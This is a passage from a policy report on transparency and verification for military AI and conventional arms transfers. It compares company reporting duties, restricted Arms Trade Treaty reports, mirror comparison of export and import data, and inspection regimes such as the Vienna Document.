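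The department confirmed in its notice that it had collected information through the January survey, but it did not name the companies or say how many there were. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in an online archive of AI laws, still listed the rule as a proposal in November 2024. President Trump revoked the executive order on 20 January 2025, before the rule had taken effect.

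The American executive order that required AI companies to report to the government lasted less than fifteen months. A president could cancel it with a signature, but Britain's export controls rest on a 2002 act of Parliament, which ministers can't cancel that way. The American reporting duty also wasn't tied to a licence that the government could take away if a company failed to comply. Under the Defense Production Act, wilfully refusing to supply information carries a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison. An executive might worry about prison, but the fine would be trivial for a large AI company.

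### Which existing duties could cover military AI

Governments already have several ways to make a company hand over information. With small changes, some of these could show which armed forces use a company's AI, though none was designed to do so.

| Existing duty | What a government could add | What it would still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Export licence | A yearly return on foreign military users | Sales at home, and remote use that needs no licence |
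| Procurement contract | A log of versions, functions and uses | Anything the ministry decides not to ask for or pass on |
| Cloud customer records | The names of military customers and how much computing they use | What the customer does with the model |
| Securities filing | Defence revenue by country | Private companies, and contracts too small to matter to investors |
| AI safety law | A confidential list of military customers | Developers below the law's thresholds |

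Export licensing is the strongest of these because a company can lose something it values. It also covers civilian products with military uses. EU governments authorised €77.6 billion of trade in such "dual-use" items in 2024, according to the European Commission. But general-purpose AI models fit the system badly, because control lists define items by technical description and the same model may draft letters for a bank and sort intelligence for an army. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department imposed export controls on the weights of the most advanced closed models, but it announced in May that it would drop the rule, just before companies had to comply.

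Remote access is also a problem because American officials have traditionally treated the use of software on someone else's servers as a service, not an export. A foreign ministry could therefore use a model for years without anyone applying for a licence. In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies should verify their foreign customers' identities and report some of those that trained large models. A ministry that only used an existing model would not have triggered that report.

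Procurement contracts could produce the most detailed information. A defence ministry can refuse to buy a model unless the supplier records each update and lets inspectors see the logs. *Capacity-Building as Risk-Reduction Infrastructure for Military AI* (Argüello, 2026) argues that most countries will buy or license their military AI, and that they should check a supplier's subcontractors, access to data and control over updates before they sign. Argüello also wants inventories of models, versions and suppliers, since "States cannot govern what they have not inventoried". She worries that buyers may come to depend on a foreign company without realising it. The same inventories would supply most of what a ministry needed for an international report. However, small countries may have little power to insist on such contract terms with a company that has much larger customers.

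Securities filings are less promising. A company listed in the United States must tell investors about customers that bring in a tenth or more of its revenue. The Pentagon's 2025 agreement with Google was worth at most $200 million, while Google's parent company had revenue of about $350 billion the year before. Even if Google had earned the full amount in one year, that would have been less than 0.1 per cent of its parent's revenue. Filings reveal more about specialist defence suppliers. For example, Palantir, which makes the Maven Smart System, reports its government revenue separately.

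AI safety laws already require the largest developers to report to a regulator, so adding a question about military customers would add little work. But lawmakers have so far deliberately excluded military use, and the companies' promises under the White House Accord do not cover customers.

The best time to ask companies for this information is therefore when the government licenses an export or buys a system. For sales abroad, the government could make a yearly return a condition of the licence, as Britain does with open licences. For sales at home, the ministry could make it a condition of the contract. The contract condition is weaker, because the ministry that would enforce it might prefer not to have the information written down.

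### What AI companies say about their military customers

Most of what AI companies publish about military use concerns what they allow. OpenAI's usage policy banned "military and warfare" uses until January 2024, when the company removed the phrase but kept a ban on developing weapons. Meta opened its Llama models to American national security agencies and their contractors in November 2024. In February 2025, Google dropped a pledge not to build AI for weapons. Anthropic said in 2024 that it could relax some restrictions for selected government agencies, for example to let them analyse foreign intelligence.

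A company's usage policy states its rules but does not list its transactions. Even the rules may be incomplete if a government customer has negotiated exceptions in a confidential contract. Companies' transparency reports tend to cover other subjects, such as how often governments request users' data or which accounts the company has closed for abuse. They do not normally list the defence ministries that pay for a model.

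A dispute in early 2026 made some contract terms public. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. In late February the Pentagon said it would designate the company a supply-chain risk, which threatened its business with other defence contractors, and Anthropic went to court. OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon at about the same time and published some of the wording.

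The public learned which uses Anthropic and the Pentagon were arguing over, but much less about how the Pentagon was already using the models. It learned this because negotiations failed. If Anthropic had quietly accepted the Pentagon's terms, there would have been no statement or court papers.

The dispute also shows a weakness in relying on companies to inform the public. A government that is both regulator and large customer can punish a supplier in ways that go well beyond withdrawing a licence. That may make the company more willing to answer the government's questions, but it also gives the company a strong reason not to say anything in public that the government would dislike. A mandatory return would at least spare companies having to choose whether to speak.

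### When a foreign military uses a model through the cloud

Suppose a defence ministry rents access to a language model from a cloud company in another country. The model was built by a developer in a third country and runs in a data centre in a fourth. No weapon crosses a border, and any of the four governments could plausibly say that one of the others should report.

The developer may not know that the ministry is a customer, because cloud companies and defence contractors resell models under their own contracts and the developer may see only its share of the revenue. Similarly, the country with the data centre may know how much electricity the building uses but not whose work is running there.

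A cloud company knows who pays for its services but has limited knowledge of how they are used. In May 2025 Microsoft said that it could not see how customers used its software on their own servers, or what Israel's defence ministry did on other companies' clouds. Journalists later reported that an Israeli military intelligence unit was storing intercepted Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft then opened a second review, which relied on its own business records and did not look at the customer's content. In September it announced that it had cut off some services to a unit of the ministry. Business records were enough for Microsoft to find a problem and act on it, but only after journalists had told it where to look.

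Only the ministry knows what its officers use the model for, so its government should report the function, as in the trial form. A second report should come from the home country of the company that contracts with the ministry, whether that is the developer, a cloud company or a defence contractor. That company knows who the customer is, which model it supplied, when access began and roughly how much the customer used it. It could send these details to its government each year, and the government could pass on a shorter version. The company could also ask the ministry to state the intended use in writing at the start, much as an arms buyer signs an end-user certificate.

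Assigning the duty to report to the contract holder would avoid counting the same arrangement three times, and companies would not have to read a customer's secret work. But it would miss purchases that ministries make through front companies. It would also miss military use of models whose weights anyone can download. An army can run a copy on its own machines without signing a contract, so only the army could report that use.

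The same is true when a military buys from a company in its own country, because no second state has a record of the sale.

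## Restricted, aggregated and withheld information

When two governments each record the same sale, the public may see neither record. An ATT member can share its report only with other members, or publish it with figures combined and details left out. The number of reports submitted therefore overstates how much governments disclose to the public.

### Restricted reports

Governments restricted 8% of the annual reports for 2015, 35% of those for 2020 and 30% of those for 2025, according to Nijs. The share stopped rising about five years ago, although *Transparency and reporting, and use of information* (2026), from Wilton Park, a British government conference centre, describes "a consistent trend toward private reporting".

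Governments restricted 4 of the 53 reports for 2015 and 21 of the 70 for 2025, so the public could read 49 reports for each year. The number of states that owed a report almost doubled over that period. Late reports may still raise the 2025 total slightly.

States in several regions restrict their reports. The Stimson Center's *Private ATT Reporting* (2025) counts 42 states that had restricted at least one annual report: 13 in Africa, 12 in Europe, 10 in the Americas and 7 in Asia. Europe has more ATT members than any other region, so its 12 are a fairly small share of its members. But Costa and Holtom find that more European governments restrict their reports or leave out important details than before.

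About a quarter of initial reports are also restricted, although they only describe a country's laws and procedures. At least 83% of the states that restricted their initial report have publicly described their arms transfer controls in another UN report, under the Programme of Action on small arms. The two reports don't cover exactly the same questions, but a government gains little by restricting information that it has published elsewhere.

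Some governments do much the same with their annual reports. The Stimson Center found that ten states restricted their ATT reports for 2024 but reported publicly to the UN Register for the same year. Mauritius, for example, published its small arms imports there, and Cyprus declared that it had no imports or exports. China published its exports of major weapons, so its restricted report may add only imports and small arms.

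Governments rarely explain why they restrict a report. When the Stimson Center and SIPRI asked them, some cited security, sensitive information or obligations under another agreement. Others said they had restricted their reports by mistake. A form that made reports public by default would prevent some of these mistakes.

Officials from more than a hundred governments may read restricted reports. Japan, South Korea and the Philippines can see China's, for example. Journalists and researchers can't, and neither can the United States unless an ally passes them on. Restricting a report therefore probably does more to spare a government public criticism than to protect military secrets.

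### Merged figures

Even a public report may reveal little if it omits the type of weapon. Russia reported sending 12 combat aircraft to Vietnam but did not name the type, so they could have been heavy fighters or light armed jets used mainly for training. By contrast, Belarus reported that the four aircraft it sent to Serbia were MiG-29s, so Serbia's neighbours could look up their range and weapons.

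Other governments name the weapon but merge the countries involved. In its report for 2024, Norway wrote that several of its major arms exports had gone to "multiple states", and Botswana wrote that its imports came from "various" ones. Ireland, Jamaica and Malta listed the buyers of some small arms without giving the number each received. Iceland gave only totals, with no trading partners or models. Such figures are of little use to someone worried about a build-up in one country.

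Costa and Holtom found seven states that always merge data on small arms in their public reports, and another 17 that have done so at least once. Treaty guidance asks for the number or value of the weapons and the other country in the deal, so a government can follow it without naming any models. In 2025 the expert group that reviews the Register recommended that states give the model or type of weapon. Forty-nine ATT members have already done this for small arms, so a lack of data is probably not the main obstacle to doing so.

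The ATT Monitor calls a report "meaningfully transparent" if the government publishes it, separates the types of weapon, names its trading partners, gives a number or value for each transfer, and makes clear whether the figures show authorised or actual transfers. According to the United Nations' *Launch of the 2026 Arms Trade Treaty Monitor report* (2026), a transcript of the press event, only 26 states met this standard for 2024, which was 23% of the states that owed a report and the lowest share on record. About a third published their reports and submitted them on time.

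Almost half had passed for 2015, when only 61 states owed a report. If the project calculated both percentages in the same way, the number that passed has fallen only from just under 30 to 26, and most of the fall in the share comes from more states joining the treaty.

Control Arms' *Transparency and Reporting* (2026) adds that more states separated their figures by type of weapon for 2024 than for 2023. This is compatible with the record low because a report that fails any one test fails overall. The project singled out Peru's report as the most consistently detailed. Peru gave the number, value, model and exporting country for each import, so a government does not need to be rich to report in detail.

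### What governments leave out

According to the Stimson Center, 15 of the 50 governments with public reports for 2024 indicated that they had used the treaty's exemption for commercial or security information. Sweden marked the value, number or trading partner of several transfers as classified. Poland reported no imports in the seven main categories, although it was buying large numbers of tanks and rocket launchers. Readers have to look in its suppliers' reports to find out what it received.

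A government can usually protect sensitive information without leaving an entry blank, by publishing either the number of items or their financial value and withholding the other. Australia gave the value of the armed drones it sent to Ukraine but not the number. Sweden gave the number of armoured vehicles, artillery pieces and aircraft it exported but classified their value. An enemy could use the number to learn how much equipment the buyer has, while the next customer would need both figures to work out what the last one paid.

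For decades, Sweden has also withheld the number of missiles it exports. Costa and Holtom report that it recently explained the practice in public for the first time, to the treaty's working group on reporting. They would like other governments to use the group in the same way.

### Ukraine as a test

ATT members that armed Ukraine after Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022 had unusually strong reasons for secrecy. Ukraine was at war, and Russia had threatened to treat such support as an act of war. The Stimson Center's *Arms Trade Transparency in Conflict* (2023) compared these members with the membership as a whole. By SIPRI's estimates, 25 of them had sent major weapons in 2022 that they were obliged to report, and 20 of those 25 had reported by August 2023.

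| Reports on 2022 | Ukraine's suppliers | All members |
|---|---|---|
| Submitted, as a share of those due | 80% | 56% |
| Restricted, as a share of those submitted | 25% | 26% |
| Indicated that information was withheld, as a share of public reports | 40% | 39% |

The suppliers were thus about as open as everyone else, but the group is small and the averages hide changes in some countries. Finland and Slovenia each restricted their report for the first time, after seven public ones. Poland and Slovakia indicated for the first time that they had withheld information.

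Eleven suppliers included transfers to Ukraine in their public reports. North Macedonia, Slovakia and Sweden did not mention any, although SIPRI lists deliveries from all three. Slovakia and Sweden indicated that their reports were incomplete, but North Macedonia did not, so readers of its report could easily conclude that it had sent nothing. A restricted report would have been better, because it would not have misled readers.

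Some governments became more open as the war went on. Germany gave no details of its military aid in the first months. By October 2022 it was regularly updating a public web page that listed the aid it had delivered and planned to send, as Holtom and colleagues describe. Its ATT report for that year was not due until the following May and did not have to cover future deliveries. But in May 2025 a new government under Friedrich Merz said it would publish much less, to keep Russia guessing.

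The Netherlands also changed its policy. In February 2023 it told other ATT members that it would leave its exports to Ukraine out of its report for security reasons, but that spring its defence ministry decided to publish more, partly to sustain public support for the aid and partly "to send a signal to both Ukraine and Russia". The Dutch report named the types of weapon sent to Ukraine but withheld most of the numbers, and explained why in a comment. The Stimson Center recommends this approach over restricting the whole report. The Netherlands still used it for 2024, reporting F-16 fighters without a number. Belgium did the same with Sidewinder missiles.

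Finland made its reports public again in stages. For 2023 it published its exports and restricted its imports, and for 2024 it published the whole report. But it indicated that it had withheld some information from the 2024 report, which was its first public report to list no small arms imports.

### How good are the reasons for secrecy?

The case for withholding numbers is strongest for missiles and ammunition. Tanks are hard to hide from satellites, but missiles are stored in crates and armies use them up. If Russia knew that Ukraine had received 60 interceptors and counted the launches, it could estimate when Ukraine would run out. The donor has a similar problem, because disclosure would also show that its own stock had shrunk by 60.

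Protecting buyers is a weaker reason to withhold information. Governments created arms reporting so that a buyer's neighbours could see what it was acquiring, and if every buyer could veto publication, the reports would contain little. Still, a government that publishes could lose a sale to one that doesn't, because the buyer may prefer secrecy.

Commercial terms, mainly the price, also deserve some protection. A company could lose money in a negotiation if its next customer knew what the last one had paid. The government can leave out the price and still publish the model, the quantity and the buyer.

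Establishing whether publication has caused harm is much harder. The Stimson Center examined what suppliers reported about Ukraine, not what Russia did with the information, and a government harmed by a disclosure might not admit it. ATT reports come out months after a transfer, so they rarely reveal a shipment still in transit, but they can help an enemy estimate stocks of weapons that last for years.

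The Dutch and German governments had intelligence that outsiders lack, and both chose to publish more in the middle of the war. They presumably judged the risk acceptable, at least for disclosing the types of weapon. Germany's later reversal shows that another government could weigh the same risk differently. On balance, there is a good case for withholding some numbers in wartime, but hardly any for restricting a description of export laws.

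### Existence and workings

Governments have an additional reason for secrecy about military AI. Marijan (2025) warns in *Through a Glass, Darkly* that too much openness about how a system works could show an enemy how to interfere with it or corrupt the data it relies on. She distinguishes internal transparency, which lets an armed force's own operators and commanders understand a system, from external transparency towards other governments and the public. Governments find the internal kind much easier to accept.

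The workings of an AI system need more protection than the model name of a tank. A hostile country that learns which tank its neighbour has bought still needs a weapon that can destroy it, but one technical detail may be enough to defeat an AI system. For example, if a loitering munition recognises vehicles mainly by their turrets, crews who know this can disguise the turrets with cheap netting.

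Governments usually have little need to keep the existence of a military AI system secret. An enemy gains little from learning that an army has software that ranks targets, since it probably assumes so already. But a government might want to hide a system that could surprise an enemy, as the United States hid its F-117 stealth aircraft for about five years after it entered service. The government could tell a few legislators at once and the public some years later.

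But disclosing that a system exists may not reassure anyone. Journalists revealed in 2023 that Israel was using AI to generate targets in Gaza. Israel said that its systems did not select targets without human involvement, but gave little information about how they worked. Marijan notes that this did not satisfy critics, who wanted to know what officers did when they approved the targets.

A government can answer part of that question without explaining the software or giving an enemy much help in disguising a truck. It can state whether a person must approve each attack, what training that person receives and whether lawyers have reviewed the system. In 2015 SIPRI proposed that states exchange such information on autonomous weapons, including their procedures for deploying a weapon and the degree of human control over it.

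### Who could see what

Governments could sort the facts about a military AI system by how much damage each would do in the wrong hands. The table gives the widest audience that seems reasonable for each.

| Fact | Widest audience | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The system exists, and its general function | Public | Rarely helps an enemy defeat it |
| Whether it attacks if the operator does nothing | Public | Matters to neighbours and to the law, and reveals no technical weakness |
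| Whether lawyers reviewed it | Public | Concerns procedure only |
| Number of munitions | Other states, and the public after a delay | Shows how long stocks would last |
| Outline of how the armed forces tested it | Other states | Builds confidence, but details could point to weak spots |
| Faults that other users might encounter | States that use the same system | They need a warning, and an enemy could exploit the fault |
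| Error rates, and how often officers reject its suggestions | Legislature | Shows whether human control is real, but also when the system fails |
| Waivers of the normal review | Legislature, with a yearly total for the public | May reveal an urgent operation |
| Training data, sensor settings and source code | The ministry's own inspectors | Could show an enemy how to defeat it |

Most of the trial form for AI systems would therefore be public. In the entry for the loitering munition, a cautious government might withhold only the number, 200. It could give a range instead, such as 100 to 500, and a neighbour could still tell whether it faced a trial batch or a large arsenal.

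Some of these choices are debatable, including how to treat error rates. The public could learn more from error rates than from almost anything else about whether a system is safe for civilians. An enemy would probably gain very little from a single average, but a great deal from a breakdown by weather, terrain and type of target. A legislature could see the breakdown and press the ministry to publish the average.

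A legislative committee can ask follow-up questions and cut a programme's funds, which no foreign government can do. Because its members serve the same state as the ministry, they also share its interest in keeping weaknesses from an enemy. The United States already reports its list of approved autonomous weapons to Congress. But neighbouring countries learn nothing from a secret hearing, and neither do a state's own citizens where the legislature has little independence. Reporting to a legislature can therefore supplement disclosure to other states but not replace it.

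Governments already share some information only with states they trust. Members of the EU and of the Wassenaar Arrangement tell their fellow members which arms exports they have refused, and some don't publish these refusals at home. Costa and Holtom explain that the information helps other governments decide on licences in time. If one government refuses a suspicious buyer, the next knows to be careful. Warnings about faulty AI systems would suit the same kind of group, because an army that finds a dangerous fault in an imported munition has good reason to tell allies that also use it. Rivals outside the group would get no reassurance from these exchanges.

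### Would confidentiality bring in reluctant states?

Negotiators might offer a confidential tier to attract governments that would otherwise refuse to report. The ATT's record gives this idea only modest support, because most of the 42 states that had restricted at least one annual report by August 2025 had also published one at some point. According to the Stimson Center, 15 of the 42 had never published a report, 17 had alternated between public and restricted reports, at least seven had moved from public to restricted reports, and at least three had moved the other way.

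States that never publish their reports are the most likely to have reported only because they could do so confidentially. Ten such states reported for 2024. Brazil and China also reported publicly to the Register, so they were willing to publish at least some of their transfers. Palestine is not a UN member state and does not report to the Register. The other seven (Antigua and Barbuda, Barbados, Côte d'Ivoire, Guatemala, Nigeria, the Philippines and Seychelles) had no Register report for that year, so other governments may see their data only because the restricted option exists.

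The option to restrict reports may thus have drawn in about seven states, roughly as many as have moved from public to restricted reports. Both numbers are uncertain. The seven may have reported only because the treaty obliges them to, not because they could restrict their reports. Some of the states that closed their reports, such as Latvia, which borders Russia, might otherwise have stopped reporting altogether. Even so, the option has clearly deprived the public of some reports it used to be able to read.

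Military AI would pose a harder problem. Restricting an ATT report mostly keeps it from the public, which may be enough for a government that fears embarrassment over an arms deal. The United States and China are more worried about each other than about the public. If both belonged to a disclosure scheme, each could read any report the other shared with all members, so confidentiality would offer them little protection. If one of them were left out, the scheme could not reassure that country. A confidential tier would probably appeal more to smaller countries that buy their AI abroad and would rather not discuss it at home.

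Governments could keep more information public by restricting individual facts instead of whole reports. The form would be public by default, and a government that withheld an entry would have to mark the gap, give a general reason and set a date for reviewing the decision. The Stimson Center recommends similar case-by-case reviews for arms transfers. It also suggests that the ATT secretariat publish combined, anonymous figures from the restricted reports. For military AI, such figures could show how many countries have weapons that attack without an operator's approval, even if some refused to be named.

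## Checking whether reports are true

A government can publish a full and detailed report that is wrong. Neither the Register nor the Arms Trade Treaty (ATT) provides for inspections, so nobody visits a port or an army base to see whether a reported shipment of 40 tanks was really 60. Anyone who doubts a figure has to compare it with the other government's report or with other evidence, such as trade journals, company statements and satellite images.

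### Comparing the two ends of a sale

UNODA's *Ukraine. Small Arms and Light Weapons* (2022) calls two-sided reporting "a built-in verification mechanism", but adds that not all of the reports match.

SIPRI (2015) tried this mirror comparison on the Register soon after that year's reports came in. It found 50 cases in which both governments had filed a report and at least one of them listed a transfer to or from the other. The two reports matched exactly in 5 cases. In 6 cases both listed the transfer but gave different numbers, and in the remaining 39 only one government listed it. The sample was small because only a few dozen states had reported by then, but one match in ten is still a poor result.

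Most of these mismatches can be explained without assuming bad intent. Some concern when a transfer counts as having happened. The United States handed several F-16 fighters over to Iraq in 2014 but left them out of its report, possibly because they only flew to Iraq in 2015. But it reported five old patrol aircraft for Pakistan that were probably still in America for upgrades. Other mismatches concern which equipment counts. For 2013 and 2014, the United States listed two unarmed C-130J transport planes, which the Register does not cover, and omitted about 30 similar or larger ones.

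Counting methods differ too. Britain reported eight Typhoon fighters for Saudi Arabia in 2014, while the manufacturer, BAE Systems, reported eleven. The British government explained that its figure was a yearly average based on licences that ran for several years. Other entries are mistakes. Ireland, for example, listed six imported machine guns under battle tanks.

Governments also disagree in ordinary trade statistics. In *Reconciling International Trade Data*, Shaar calculated that world trade in 2016 totaled $14.7 trillion using the higher of the two governments' figures for each flow, and $11.8 trillion using the lower. UN Comtrade's *Guidelines on Analyzing and Reducing Bilateral Asymmetry* (2019) recommend, among other things, that importers record which country sent the goods and value them without international freight and insurance, so that both sides measure the same thing. If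 customs services can't agree even on goods they tax, a mismatch between two arms reports is a reason to ask questions but only weak evidence of lying.

The treaty does not make anyone responsible for asking governments to explain discrepancies in their reports. ATT Monitor (2018) compared the exports and imports in members' reports for 2016 and sorted the discrepancies by type, but governments do not have to respond to its findings. Bales and Mutschler (2016), in *After the First Annual Reports to the Arms Trade Treaty*, wanted members to use standard templates so that readers could compare reports. They also wanted members to state openly when they withheld a transfer, which would let readers tell whether a missing sale had been kept secret or forgotten.

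Mirror comparison cannot detect a deal that both governments leave out. India and the United States both omitted five P-8I maritime patrol aircraft that India received in 2014, although the United States reported the anti-ship missiles that went with them. Britain and Ireland both omitted an armed patrol ship. These omissions look like differences of interpretation or carelessness, but a buyer and a seller could hide a sale deliberately in the same way.

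### How much the comparison covers

Two governments' reports can be compared only if both have filed one. By Nijs's count, 61% of the states that owed an ATT report for 2025 had filed it by 27 August 2026. If states report independently of one another, the chance that two randomly chosen states from that group have both reported is about 37% (0.61 × 0.61). Some of the reports are restricted to governments inside the treaty. Without those, the reporting rate is 43%, and the chance that anyone outside the treaty can compare two states' reports falls to about 18% (0.43 × 0.43).

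The table also gives the chance that a reader has a report from only one of the two states, or from neither. The last row gives these chances for the reports that the Register received in 2025.

| Reader | Reports available | Both states | One state only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATT member | 70 of 115 | 37% | 48% | 15% |
| Outsider reading ATT reports | 49 of 115 | 18% | 49% | 33% |
| Anyone reading the Register | 75 of 193 | 15% | 48% | 37% |

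These percentages count every pair of states equally, including pairs that have never traded arms. In practice, a few large exporters make most of the sales and usually report them, so the exporter in a typical shipment is much more likely to have filed a report than a state picked at random.

If exporters always reported, the share of sales reported by both sides would rise to the importers' reporting rate. A treaty member could then see both reports for 61% of sales between members, and an outsider could see both for 43% if the exporters also published theirs. The true figures probably lie between these and the ones in the table, since some large exporters report late or restrict their reports.

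Reporting is weaker among importers than exporters. SIPRI (2026) counted 162 recipients of major arms from 2021 to 2025, and the five largest took only 35% of the total, so good reporting by a handful of buyers would not cover most of the trade. Some of the biggest buyers have also been among the least forthcoming. In 2015, SIPRI found that Saudi Arabia had never reported to the Register and that Turkey was the only Middle Eastern state that had reported for 2014.

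No AI that a country develops for its own forces has a report at both ends, however many states take part, because there is no buyer abroad to file the second one. A government could ask the company for a report and compare it with the ministry's, but other countries would receive both through that same government, which could change either of them first. Mirror comparison would work reasonably well for countries that import drones or rent models from abroad, but not at all for most of what the American and Chinese armed forces use.

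### What researchers find that governments leave out

SIPRI has the best-known independent count of arms transfers. Its database goes back to 1950 and relies entirely on open sources, such as newspapers, defence magazines, company announcements, budget papers and governments' own reports. SIPRI's researchers use these to build an entry for each deal, with the supplier, the buyer, the type of weapon, the number ordered and the years of delivery. When the sources conflict or have gaps, they estimate, and they revise old entries as better evidence appears. To add up weapons as different as frigates and missiles, they give each type a fixed value based on what it costs to produce, regardless of what the buyer paid.

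Official documents do not settle every dispute. Fleurant, writing as a member of the SIPRI team, describes finding different figures in different reports from the same government, with no clear account of what each one covered.

The cases below all come from SIPRI's 2015 comparison of Register reports with its own database.

| Transfer | Official report | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| F-16 fighters, United States to Egypt, 2013 | 20 | 8 delivered before the United States suspended deliveries |
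| P-8I aircraft, United States to India, 2014 | None from either state | 5 delivered |
| Typhoon fighters, Britain to Saudi Arabia, 2014 | 8 | 11, according to the manufacturer |
| Frigate, Britain to Oman, 2014 | None from Britain | 1 delivered |
| Storm Shadow missiles, Britain to Saudi Arabia, 2013 | None from Britain | Deliveries continuing, according to the manufacturer, number unknown |

Every transfer missing from the American reports had been disclosed elsewhere, in a Pentagon or State Department publication or in a statement by the manufacturer. Britain's omission of Storm Shadow is more serious, because Britain had never mentioned these missiles in any report to the Register, although they clearly fall under its definitions. The manufacturer had disclosed that it was delivering the missiles to Saudi Arabia but not how many, so the researchers could not say how many Saudi Arabia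 had.

Governments' reports can also improve the researchers' information. Ukraine's and Turkey's reports for 2014 seemed consistent with other sources and contained details that nobody had published before.

Open sources work best for large weapons, which photographers can recognise and companies like to advertise, and less well for small arms. *Censored Regression for Modelling International Small Arms Trading* (2019) models the small arms trade using figures for 1992 to 2014 from NISAT, a Norwegian project that collected data on it. The model predicts how much one country should export to another from factors such as the buyer's economy, the distance between the two countries and their past trade. Where reported exports fall well below the prediction, the paper flags possible under-reporting, and Russia and Turkey stood out. Investigators can use these flags to decide where to look, but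 a flag doesn't prove that a particular shipment took place, since a country may have political reasons to sell less than the model predicts.

Nobody could build such a model for military AI yet, because there are no past figures to fit it to. An open-source database would be easier to start. Researchers could collect procurement notices, budget lines, trade fair brochures and battlefield footage, much as SIPRI does for tanks. Their main problem would be exaggeration. Companies have little reason to overstate how many drones they sell, but they have a strong reason to call an ordinary autopilot "autonomous", and researchers can't check that claim from a photograph of the drone.

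### Inspectors who can count

Under the OSCE's Vienna Document, European states exchange yearly data on their forces and accept a limited number of visits from foreign officers to check it. Each state must accept up to three inspections a year of areas on its territory, for instance where another state suspects a large exercise. On separate evaluation visits, officers go to a single unit's normal base and compare its personnel and major weapons with the declaration, so if a government has declared 31 tanks in a battalion, they can count them.

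A state that introduces a new type of major weapon must also show it to the other members within a year, so that their inspectors can recognise it on later visits. The host may keep visitors out of sensitive places, and the quotas leave most units unvisited in any given year.

Before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the Vienna Document did much of what its designers wanted. According to SIPRI's *Conventional arms control and regulation of new weapon technologies* (2023), it made it possible to draw attention to the Russian build-up near the border. Ukraine used the document's procedures that month to demand an explanation, and Russia did not give one. But the document could not reverse the escalation or prevent the invasion. By then governments, and anyone who bought commercial satellite images, could see the troops without it, but they disagreed about what Russia meant to do with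 them.

Russia stopped supplying its yearly data after the invasion. The document was still formally in force on 1 January 2026, according to SIPRI, but it can do little to reassure Russia's neighbours while Russia does not take part. SIPRI also finds that many states have become less willing to accept transparency measures of any kind, because they believe an adversary could gain from them.

### Why states refuse inspections

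That fear has a long history. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that it is the main obstacle to arms control, and they set out the reasoning in a model of two states. One of them could arm in secret. The other can respond with sanctions, weapons of its own or war. Both would be better off with a deal in which the first stays unarmed and the second makes concessions in return. The first state will keep to such a deal only if

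δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret effort to arm succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that monitors detect an effort that has not yet succeeded. S is the largest reward the other side can offer for compliance, G is how much better off the cheater would be with the new weapons than if caught, k is the cost of arming, and δ discounts the future. In the model, a successful effort becomes known at once, so a cheater loses the reward with probability λ + τ(1 − λ). If λ is 10% and τ is 50%, that probability is 55%. Better monitoring raises it, and above some minimum level of monitoring, cheating is no longer worthwhile.

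An arms control deal needs enough monitoring to deter cheating, but not so much that it exposes the monitored state. Inspectors who come to look for one weapon also learn where the base's defences are and what else is parked there. Beyond a certain level of openness, the monitoring state would gain more by using this knowledge, in an attack or an arms race, than by keeping the deal. For some weapons, any monitoring thorough enough to deter cheating would also reveal too much.

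Coe and Vaynman find this trade-off in different settings. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections partly because they would have shown how little it had, which its navy minister called the "bareness of the cupboard". Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, but it kept obstructing inspectors because it feared that the United States would use what they learned to overthrow Saddam Hussein. The obstruction made Iraq look guilty, and the inspections never reassured anyone enough to prevent the 2003 war.

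The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 shows how negotiators can ease the trade-off between verification and secrecy. The United States first proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", then realised that it could not accept Soviet inspectors in its own factories on those terms. It later proposed access to a single production site, with a sensor that would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the technical details of other missiles. Both sides decided that this would catch enough violations, although it would miss some.

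In principle, a neutral inspector could solve the problem by seeing everything and reporting only whether a state had complied. Both sides would have to trust the inspector to report violations and keep everything else secret. The United States reportedly infiltrated UNSCOM, the UN body that inspected Iraq, so Iraq had reason to fear that inspections would expose its secrets.

The theory deals with agreements that limit weapons, while a disclosure duty sets no limits. A state that may build whatever it likes has less to gain from a false declaration, so its neighbours can manage with weaker checks. But it also gets less in return for admitting inspectors, because its neighbours have not promised to restrain themselves. States that will not accept limits have so far shown little interest in accepting inspectors just to confirm a list.

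### Applying the trade-off to software

Suppose a government declares that its loitering munitions attack vehicles but never people, and a neighbour wants proof. An inspector who counts tanks learns only how many there are, but one who gets the munition's software could take home a copy that works as well as the original. The neighbour could also search the software for weaknesses.

Even complete access might not prove that a report is true. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, point out that arms control has relied on physical measurements that experts on both sides can repeat. Under the INF Treaty, for example, inspectors used a neutron detector to tell the banned SS-20 missile from the permitted SS-25, which looked identical from outside. AI has no comparable instrument. Researchers have made some progress in understanding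 the inner workings of neural networks, but Fujimoto and Benz judge that these methods can't yet produce evidence that experts everywhere would accept. An inspector's conclusion would also apply only to the version inspected, which the army could replace hours later.

So software seems to need very intrusive monitoring, though very little would be tolerable. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, reach a similar conclusion from the history of 24 military technologies. They compare how easily an outsider can tell each technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and how widely armed forces and the economy use it. When the uses are hard to tell apart, the technology needs close inspection, but close inspection is dangerous if the technology is in use everywhere. They call this combination a "dead zone", which includes cyber weapons, recent drones, motor vehicles, modern biotechnology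 and space technology since about 1970. The only arms control agreement they find there is the Biological Weapons Convention, which has serious verification problems.

The American and Soviet talks on anti-satellite weapons, which failed in three rounds between 1978 and 1989, illustrate the difficulty. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it. Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked to list the American space shuttle as a banned weapon. The Americans refused, but struggled to find a way to prove that the shuttle was harmless. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that it could not verify a comprehensive ban, and that inspections thorough enough to help would create an unacceptable risk.

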